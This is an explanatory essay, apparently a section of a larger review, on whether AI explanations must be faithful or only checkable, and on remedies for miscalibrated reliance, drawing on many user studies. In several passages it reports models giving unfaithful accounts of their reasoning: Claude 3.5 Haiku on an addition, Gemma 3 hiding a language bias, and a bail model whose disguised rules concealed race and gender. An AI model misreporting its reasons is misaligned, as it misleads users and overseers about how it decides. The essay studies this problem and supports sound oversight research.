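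Participants would review a series of applications from one model, including both right and wrong recommendations, and decide whether to follow each one. A further group would see no explanations. With R and W again standing for the shares of right and wrong recommendations that people accept, the effect of faithfulness on discrimination would be:

effect = (R − W with faithful explanations) − (R − W with unfaithful explanations)

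Any benefit from faithfulness should grow as participants see more applications and can judge whether the recommendations follow the stated reason. The researchers could also let half the participants change an applicant's income or employment and see the new recommendation. If faithfulness helped only that half, the problem would be that the others lacked evidence. If it helped neither half, participants might not be using the evidence they had, or knowing the real reason might not help them judge the recommendation.

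Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If people accepted about 70% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, the researchers would need roughly 2,800 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and about 11,300 for a 5-point effect. At 20 judgements per person, that means about 140 people for the larger effect or 565 for the smaller one, not counting the group without explanations. The experiment would need more people than this, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

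Purpose-built models might not write explanations like those of commercial chatbots, so researchers could run a second experiment with planted cues, such as a professor's opinion. Half the cues would point to right answers and half to wrong ones. Using only cases where the cue changed the model's answer, researchers would compare explanations that disclosed the cue with explanations that didn't. Disclosing the cue would change the explanation's content as well as its faithfulness, so this experiment couldn't fully separate the effects of the two. It could show whether disclosure helps people reject wrong answers and whether it also makes them reject right ones.

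## Must an explanation be faithful to help, or only checkable?

Without such an experiment, the case for faithful explanations rests partly on argument. Some researchers think faithfulness hardly matters as long as an explanation is checkable, meaning that a person can easily use it to test whether the answer is right. Others think trust based on a false account of a system is unsafe, even if the answer is right. The two groups often have different decisions in mind, and someone checking one answer needs different information from someone deciding whether to use a system for the next thousand cases.

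### Explanations that work like proofs

Suppose a language model answers that 8,051 isn't a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in seconds. The check works whether the model calculated the factors, reproduced them from its training text or guessed, and even if it also gave a false account of how it found them. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but a reader could still use that account to check the sum.

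*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the system's answer. It compares this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours, so that no two neighbouring countries match, can take a very long search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once. Similarly, if an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the answer by following the path. Without the path, she has to solve the maze herself or trust the system.

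Such checks can show that an explanation is wrong without showing that the answer is wrong. If a drawn path crosses a wall, the path fails, but the maze may still have another way out. The explanation also has to fit the question. When the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit won't help much, but that the shortest paths to all three would. The form of an explanation matters less than this fit. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may go on to express disappointment.

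Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, a person and an AI system together did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, the team did just as well when the person saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so this isn't an independent test. Two of the five successes also involved interactive explanations, which may have helped for other reasons.

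### What it costs to check

A checkable explanation doesn't help people who don't check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

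In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path. Seeing it made no detectable difference in smaller mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the problem and the risk of just accepting the answer. An explanation changes little if checking it takes almost as much work as solving the problem.

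The other experiments support this account. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with them as without an explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

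These experiments are evidence against the idea that an explanation has to be faithful to improve reliance. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and generated paths to match, so no path could describe a computation that had produced an answer, yet the paths still improved reliance. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because any path to a wrong exit has to cross a wall. A language model's explanation for a wrong diagnosis, or for a wrong claim about Brazil's population, can be free of mistakes that are as easy to see.

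### Trust that depends on the system

The case for faithfulness starts from the idea that trust should result from a system's actual trustworthiness. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call such trust "warranted". Their test, like the one Miller later proposed, is to make the system better or worse and see how much people's trust changes. The more it changes, the more of it was warranted.

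Suppose a company builds an accurate model and gives it an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface will usually get good answers, but her trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the company replaced the model with a bad one. A loan officer's trust is also unwarranted if he trusts a model only because its stated reasons mention income, since a model that decides by postcode could give the same reasons.

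Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use the word "contract" for what people are trusting a system to do, and they insist that researchers state it. Stating the contract makes their disagreement with Fok and Weld much smaller. Suppose the contract is that the model's answers are right. If the model got worse at finding factors, more of its multiplications would come out wrong, and a user who checked them would accept fewer answers. Her trust would depend on the model's ability, so a checkable explanation can produce warranted trust even if it is unfaithful.

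Suppose instead that the contract is that the model ignores postcodes. An officer can check that the applicant earns what the explanation states and that the repayments would take up half of it. But both figures would be correct even if the postcode had determined the model's output, so checking them gives her no warranted trust that the model ignores postcodes.

### A single decision, in numbers

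A simple calculation shows what an explanation has to do to improve individual decisions. Suppose an AI system answers 100 multiple-choice questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts an answer if the explanation convinces her, and otherwise works out her own. She is right on 60% of the questions she answers herself, whichever answers she rejects. R is again the share of right answers she accepts, and W the share of wrong ones. Then:

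correct final answers = 80R + 0.6 × [80(1 − R) + 20(1 − W)]

The first part counts the right answers she accepts, and the second counts the questions she gets right on her own. The acceptance rates below are invented:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Faithful but opaque explanation | 90% | 90% | 78 |
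| Unfaithful but checkable explanation | 90% | 40% | 84 |
| Faithful explanation that exposes bad reasons | 90% | 30% | 85.2 |
| Faithful explanation that gives the same bad reason every time | 50% | 50% | 70 |

An opaque explanation, such as a list of thousands of numerical weights, could be perfectly accurate and still convince the user equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. She rejects ten answers roughly at random and replaces them with her own, which are less reliable. With the checkable explanation, she rejects 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and gets 12 of those 20 questions right herself. Together with the 72 right answers she accepted, that gives her 84 right answers.

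Fok and Weld call the case in the last row "right for the wrong reason". If a system relies on something irrelevant but is usually right, a truthful account of its reasoning can lead people to reject correct answers.

The same calculation can be written for any system:

accuracy = ap + (1 − a)h + p(1 − p)(R − W)

Here p is the system's accuracy, h is the user's own accuracy, and a is the share of the system's answers the user accepts. The first two terms give the accuracy of someone who accepts that many answers at random. The last term is what the user gains by accepting correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, each 10-point increase in discrimination adds 1.6 correct answers per hundred.

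Faithfulness doesn't appear in this formula, so it can affect a single decision only by changing which answers the user accepts. The faithful explanation that exposes bad reasons does slightly better than the unfaithful checkable one only because I assumed it would convince the user of fewer wrong answers.

However, accepting right answers more often than wrong ones isn't always enough to beat accepting everything. A user who accepts 90% of right answers must accept fewer than about 73% of wrong ones to do better. Real explanations may not make users that selective. Palod and colleagues found that people shown reasoning traces accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. At those rates, the user would finish with 77.5 correct answers, more than the 72.8 she would get at their rates for answers alone, but fewer than the 80 she would get by accepting everything.

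The calculation also assumes that the user does equally well on all the questions she answers herself. But the questions an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too. If she were right on only 40% of the questions the system got wrong, she would get 81.6 answers right with the checkable explanation instead of 84.

Even the full gain of four correct answers may not be worth the effort. At 50 cents per correct answer, the higher rate in the maze experiment, the gain is worth $2, or 2 cents for each of the hundred explanations she has to check. At one cent per correct answer, it is worth 4 cents in total, so skipping the checks would be reasonable.

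### Answers that people can check

When the user can check a single answer, an explanation can help without being faithful, as long as it convinces her more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people judge whether an answer is correct, and distinguishes this from how well it helps them predict a model's behaviour. It reports that rewriting justifications can improve their scores without retraining the model, but only if the rewrite adds outside information suited to the subject. This fits the result that links to sources helped people more than the chatbot's own explanations did.

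In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) object that Fok and Weld overstate the importance of checkability, because a signal can improve a decision without showing whether the system's answer is right. For example, a warning that a system is often wrong might lead a doctor to make better use of what she knows about the patient. Guo and colleagues propose judging explanations by how much they improve a particular decision, compared with the greatest improvement possible from the available information.

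A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews includes a case where explanations helped without being faithful or checkable. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they could have gained that much simply by accepting more of its advice, right or wrong.

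This doesn't refute Fok and Weld. They ask when people and AI do better together than either does alone, and in that experiment the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations brought no significant improvement overall.

### Answers that people can't check

No explanation can prove that an applicant will repay a loan. An AI system may make the same recommendation for two applicants with identical forms, and one may repay while the other loses his job and defaults. A loan officer can check the facts in an explanation but can't tell from them for certain whether the recommendation is right.

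A faithful explanation can still help if the user can recognise a bad reason. Fok and Weld mention an AI system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor may be unsure whether the patient has cancer but can see that the mark is irrelevant. The highlighting has to be faithful for this to work. If the system relied on the mark but highlighted a shadow inside the lung, the doctor would find nothing wrong.

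Even then, she shouldn't always reject the diagnosis. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own. She does better to overrule the system if it is right on only 50% of the scans where it relies on such marks, but worse if it is right on 70% of them, perhaps because the marks come from a scanner used mainly for very ill patients. The explanation gives her the system's reason, but she also needs to know how often the system is right when it uses that reason.

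A patient who reads the same explanation probably can't judge the reason. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that explanations can produce warranted trust only in people who understand the system's real reasoning and have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. For everyone else, they suggest evidence from outside that reasoning, such as the system's record in use, its results on test cases or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. This evidence has to come from cases like the ones the user cares about, because a good record with adults may not apply to children.

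*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. But it also warns that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are compatible if each applies to a different part of an explanation. A doctor can safely use a list of evidence for and against a diagnosis if she checks each item against the scan and the patient's notes, but she still can't assume that the model gave those items any weight.

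Therefore, when users can't check an answer, the system's track record is usually a better guide than its explanation. A faithful explanation can help people who are able to recognize a bad reason, but an unfaithful one is likely to mislead them, because it can present a good reason in place of the bad one the system used.

### One decision or a standing policy

People also decide when to use a system at all. A photographer may leave a camera on automatic exposure but switch to manual in snow, where the automatic setting is often wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging such decisions. We can judge reliance by its outcome, as the usual definition of appropriate reliance does, or by the person's strategy, in which case reliance is appropriate if she had reason to expect the system to do better than she would. By the second standard, an officer who follows a model that is nearly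 always right hasn't made a mistake when the model happens to be wrong.

Judging a strategy requires some idea of how the system will perform on unseen cases. Suppose the loan officer has read hundreds of explanations that mention income and concludes that the model decides by income, when it actually decides by postcode. The bank asks whether the model could decide small loans in her town without review. Income and postcode point to the same decision for 90 of every 100 applicants there. The model is right for 90% of those 90 applicants but only 40% of the other ten, so it makes 85 correct decisions per 100. Officers make 80, so letting the model decide these loans would increase accuracy.

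The bank then asks about a second town, where many well-paid people have moved into poorer districts. Income and postcode agree for only 60 of every 100 applicants there. The officer believes that the model ignores postcodes, so sees no reason for concern and agrees again. But the model gets 54 of the 60 right and only 16 of the other 40, a total of 70. The policy now leads to ten fewer correct decisions per hundred than the bank would make without it.

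| Correct decisions per 100 | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 80 | 80 |
| The model decides everything | 85 | 70 |
| The model decides when income and postcode agree, officers decide the rest | 89 | 86 |

An officer who knew that the model used postcodes could have chosen the policy in the last row, which does best in both towns (assuming that officers are right 80% of the time on either kind of application). She could also have told the bank that deciding by postcode might be unlawful, even if it was accurate. Nobody reads the forms under a standing policy, but an officer who still reviewed each one might notice when the stated reason for refusing a well-paid applicant was low income.

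Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a similar decision with 41 law students. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would be risky to release on bail. Among students who saw the model's real rules, 9.1% trusted it enough to use it. Another group saw substitute rules that used factors such as previous time in jail instead of race and gender. These rules matched about 98% of the model's predictions, and 88% of the students who saw them trusted the model.

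The groups were small, but the difference was very large, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The substitute rules would have correctly predicted the model's output for most defendants, but they were a bad guide to whether a court should use the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still cite entirely the wrong factor, if that factor always occurs together with the one the model uses.

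Language models have hidden defects that matter more for policies than for single decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B approved 4.8 percentage points more loan applications when the text suggested the applicant was proficient in English, but its reasoning seldom included this as a justification. If a bank used the model to assess 10,000 applicants with weak English, it would approve about 480 fewer than if the same people had seemed proficient.

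The stated reasons of current models are of some use for decisions of this kind. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations made predictions of a model's other answers 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. But the new cases closely resembled the original ones, so the results are little evidence of how explanations would help in a town with a different population. Some of the worst failures also involved ordinary characteristics that a loan officer would expect a good explanation to cover. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's level of education made a badly misleading explanation about 40% more likely, and changing their occupation made one about 25% more likely.

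A user making a standing decision therefore needs either a faithful account of how the system decides or good evidence of how it performs on the cases the policy will cover. Convincing explanations of individual answers are not enough, even if she can check every fact in them. The record from the first town wouldn't have helped with the second, but a faithful explanation could have warned the officer before the model decided any applications there.

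## What makes reliance follow what a model really does?

A bank that wants its officers to follow the loan model only where it is right could hope that developers will train models to report their reasons more accurately. It could also try four remedies that don't need a faithful explanation: telling officers how well the model performs, linking the claims in an explanation to their sources, making officers think before they accept a recommendation, or changing how the explanation is written. Researchers have tested versions of all four, and several made people reject more wrong answers. But people would also reject more wrong answers if they simply became more cautious about everything, so the harder test is whether they still accept the right ones.

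### Telling people how well a system performs

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what people expect of a system from what they experience with it. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. For each image, the system scored the likelihood of melanoma and how familiar the image was to the model, and showed a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction.

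The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five introductions and one of five image sets. The introductions contained no example predictions, two confident ones, two unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot. The image sets differed in how often the system was right and in the kinds of mistakes it made. Because each introduction appeared with every set, the researchers could estimate the effects of expectations and experience separately.

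The set of images accounted for 6.4% of the variation in how much people trusted individual predictions, and the introduction for another 5.4%. Ventura and colleagues also measured miscalibration, the distance between a person's ratings and benchmarks such as the system's accuracy on that set. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in miscalibration, and the introduction for about 3%. They conclude that experience with the system matters more than what people hear about it beforehand.

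The 31% is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the benchmark changes from set to set. Suppose the system were right on 50% of one set and 70% of another, and everyone rated their trust in the system at 70. People with the first set would be off by 20 points and people with the second by none. The set would then explain all the variation in miscalibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference between them. The 6.4% doesn't have this problem, and it is close to the figure for the introductions.

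Participants also never learned which predictions were right, which may be why their trust became no better calibrated over the 15 images. Among the introductions, only the demonstration of the system's limits had a fairly consistent effect, mainly compared with showing no examples. The study collected ratings, so it can't show whether participants would have followed the advice differently.

Disclosing a system's limits takes little effort and gives people true information about it, but doesn't make the explanation of any single answer truer or easier to check. Disclosure can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they can see when a limit applies. Someone who knows that the system makes more mistakes on blurred images can be more careful with them. Similarly, a bank could test its loan model on pairs of forms that differ only in postcode, then tell officers how often the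 recommendation changed and for which districts.

### Linking claims to evidence

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and points from the papers that the answer left out. This makes an answer easier to check, though the software that finds the claims misses some. In a test on biomedical abstracts, it found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked.

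Twenty-six NASA researchers used the tool for one task and an interface with ordinary source citations for another. In each task they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft by a language model about four papers on Mars exploration. These were the average results:

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
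| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the change in reliance was not (p = 0.313). A researcher who measured only trust might have reported that the tool made people more careful, although they edited the drafts no more than before. Time pressure is one likely reason. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them was easy compared with solving the problem.

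With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also relied on it more, editing its text less (r = 0.57). With PaperTrail this correlation almost disappeared (r = 0.06). Both figures are imprecise because there were so few people, but they suggest that how well trust ratings predict behaviour can depend on the interface.

Lower trust might not mean that people had noticed the model's mistakes. Participants complained of a cluttered screen and slow responses, and some of that frustration may have affected how they rated the model. The questionnaire asked about the model, not the interface, but trust and usability ratings were strongly correlated in both conditions (r = 0.74 and 0.73).

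The reliance measure counts how many words people changed in the draft, not whether the changes improved it. One participant questioned the model to check its accuracy and then left the draft alone. That person would get the highest possible reliance score, the same as someone who never read the draft. So we can't tell from the experiment whether PaperTrail helped people distinguish accurate output from inaccurate output. Kim and colleagues used questions with known answers and found that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

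### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick judgements so that people think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. An AI system's interface might make people commit to their own answer before it shows them the system's.

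The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal, with help from an AI. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw an ordinary explanation and 48% if the interface also forced them to think. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary explanation and 27% with forcing. People without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from the wrong advice.

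Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They must therefore have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, for example, these averages imply that accuracy fell by about 5 points on the rest. Discrimination would then have risen by around 11 points with almost no change in overall accuracy, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

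Forcing also made the system seem more complex, and it may not help everyone equally. Among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The first group had followed wrong advice more often to begin with, and the two reductions are too similar to show that forcing works better for that group.

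Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to improve people's reliance on language models in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with its explanation. A second group saw the same text followed by a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw text that argued for an answer without stating it.

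These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

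Highlighting mostly made people more cautious. Their acceptance of wrong advice fell by 18 points, but their acceptance of right advice also fell, by 14 points. Leaving the answer unstated struck a better balance between the two. Only the disclaimer raised acceptance of right advice while lowering acceptance of wrong advice. This is surprising because the disclaimer was identical on every answer, so it couldn't show which answers were wrong. If it worked, it did so by prompting people to use what they already knew.

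The evidence that the disclaimer worked is not strong. Bo and colleagues report p = 0.04 for its effect, but their tests appear to be one-sided, since two equal rates elsewhere in the results have a p-value of 0.5. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Treating every answer as independent gives the 17-point gain a margin of error of about 20 points. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

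None of the remedies clearly improved discrimination on the bean estimates. The group that had to infer the answer was left to do the last step of the model's calculation, but many people ignored the advice instead. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as accepting it, acceptance fell from 80% to 45% for helpful advice and from 61% to 45% for unhelpful advice. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, dropped from 19 points to zero, and people spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first estimate.

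Even the comparison group had to answer alone before seeing any advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of the remedies on people who had already thought about the question.

### Stepping in when reliance goes wrong

People might not ignore a warning that appears only when they seem to be relying badly on a system. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested this with 70 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants either let the drone inspect the road or inspected an image of the road themselves. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. In a separate test, people were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in a storm, so participants should have used the drone in good weather and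 inspected the images themselves in a storm.

The screen showed everyone the drone's current reliability. Some participants could also get the message "This choice might not be a good idea" after repeatedly choosing the less reliable option. Among people who started in good weather, those who could get this message did 19% of inspections by hand before the storm and 50% during it. For those who could not, the figures were 23% and 28%. The accurate reliability display alone hardly changed what people did, perhaps because they had stopped looking at it.

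The message was supposed to encourage people who started in the storm to use the drone once the weather improved. In good weather, those who got the message did 22% of inspections by hand, compared with 32% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such cues reduce overreliance than that they reduce underreliance.

The message helped because it depended on whether the drone or the person was likely to do better, even though it contained nothing about how the drone reached its answers. To issue it, the designers had to estimate the drone's and the person's success rates under each set of conditions. They could do so in a simulation with two kinds of weather, but a bank would find it much harder to know when its model is better than a particular loan officer.

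In the first experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors accepted 26% of a simulated AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore tried giving people reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high.

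They tested the full method with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and two groups of 30 people who answered school science questions. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of right answers with the method and 65.1% without it. When trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of wrong answers with it and 56.4% without it. The researchers report that, over all cases of low or high trust, the sum of the two error rates fell from 83.5 to 68.2 percentage points with the method. Discrimination, which is 100 minus this sum, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points.

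This is one of the few remedies that reduced both kinds of error, but the groups were small and the figures cover only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. The timing seemed to matter, since in the earlier experiments reasons for the answer helped less when people saw them every time, and they made the doctors' decisions worse.

The reasons against an answer may also have been more truthful than most. The software had the model answer each question ten times and recommended the most common answer. It then took the counterargument from a run in which the model had reached the other answer, if there was one. When people saw a counterargument, they therefore had evidence that the model's answers varied. Two-sided explanations written on request don't necessarily show this.

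Srinivasan and Thomason also tried changing only the timing. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced overreliance. When trust was low, showing them a false message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking didn't help.

The method's main drawback is that it requires a measure of how much the user trusts the system. Participants learned the right answer after each question and then rated their trust from 0 to 10, which few people would do in ordinary use. Attempts to infer trust from the interaction were too inaccurate to identify when it was low or high. A system with this information could also use it to make people accept bad advice, and Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

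### Changing what the explanation says

Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, tested whether a system earns more appropriate trust by admitting that it may be biased. They had 160 people estimate the calories in 15 photographed dishes with an AI assistant that was right on 11 of them. One group saw a basic explanation, and the others saw explanations that stressed the assistant's confidence and abilities, its decision process, or possible biases in its data or algorithm.

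For each dish, participants could tick a box to say that the assistant would estimate better than they would. They then chose between its answer and their own. The researchers counted trust as appropriate if people believed in the better estimator and also chose it. Sometimes people chose the better estimator despite having indicated the opposite belief, which the researchers counted as an inconsistency with a good outcome. Adding the two gives the share of rounds in which people made the better choice:

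| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Better choice despite stated belief | Better choice in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.8% | 32.7% | 74.5% |
| Confidence and abilities | 43.3% | 28.5% | 71.8% |
| Decision process | 41.0% | 30.2% | 71.2% |
| Possible bias | 55.2% | 21.8% | 77.0% |

Admitting possible bias raised appropriate trust by 13 points, which is the paper's main result. But it raised the share of better choices by only 2.5 points, a difference chance could easily produce. Most of the improvement in appropriate trust came from people's choices matching their stated beliefs more often. An unticked box counted as a belief that the person was the better estimator, so some of the mismatch may reflect people who didn't bother to tick it. Overtrust was slightly more common with the admission of bias than with the basic explanation (8.8% of rounds versus 5.0%).

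Admitting a real bias can make an explanation more accurate, but a general admission doesn't show which answers the bias affects. A loan officer who reads on every form that the model may be biased still doesn't know which decisions were based on the applicant's postcode. She may even trust the model more because the admission seems honest.

Another approach is to have the model lay out its reasoning for a reader. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 to solve school mathematics problems in self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, premises and partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and could correct a single step without starting again. This should make mistakes easier to find, but the traces were about three times as long as ordinary ones.

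Eighty people each checked four solutions, two right and two wrong. Those who saw the new format rated it easier to use than the others rated ordinary reasoning (6.09 out of 7, against 5.69) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. With half the solutions wrong, that is a discrimination of 24 points for the new format and 36 for ordinary reasoning. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format correctly identified any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning.

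These differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the format makes people worse at checking. It does show that people can find reasoning more useful without getting better at judging it. Schröppel suggests that the format's extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of its clearer structure.

### Better judgement or more caution

The difference between discrimination and caution matters most when a model is usually right. In the logic experiment by Bo and colleagues, about half the advice was wrong, which favours any remedy that makes people reject more of it. Suppose people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates, but the advice was right in 90% of the cases where they disagreed with it. The table shows how often they would make the right decision about whether to switch:

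| | Advice right half the time | Advice right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| With a disclaimer | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| With the answer left unstated | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated improve decisions when half the advice is wrong, but make them worse when only a tenth is wrong. These results don't predict what would happen with a better model, because people would probably accept more of its advice. But they show why reducing overreliance isn't enough to recommend a remedy.

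The more promising remedies give people information that differs between good and bad advice. The drone's warning depended on the weather, and the counterarguments depended on whether the language model had ever reached another answer. Wording matched to a model's confidence works similarly. None of these remedies requires the model to describe its own computation correctly.

A bank could apply the same idea to the loan model's hidden use of postcodes. Its software could run every application a second time with a different postcode and alert the officer if the recommendation changed. She would then have evidence that the postcode had influenced the model, even if its stated reason was still low income. The extra runs would cost money, and they would reveal only the influences that somebody had thought to test. The alert wouldn't show which of the two recommendations was right, so she would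 still have to judge the application herself.
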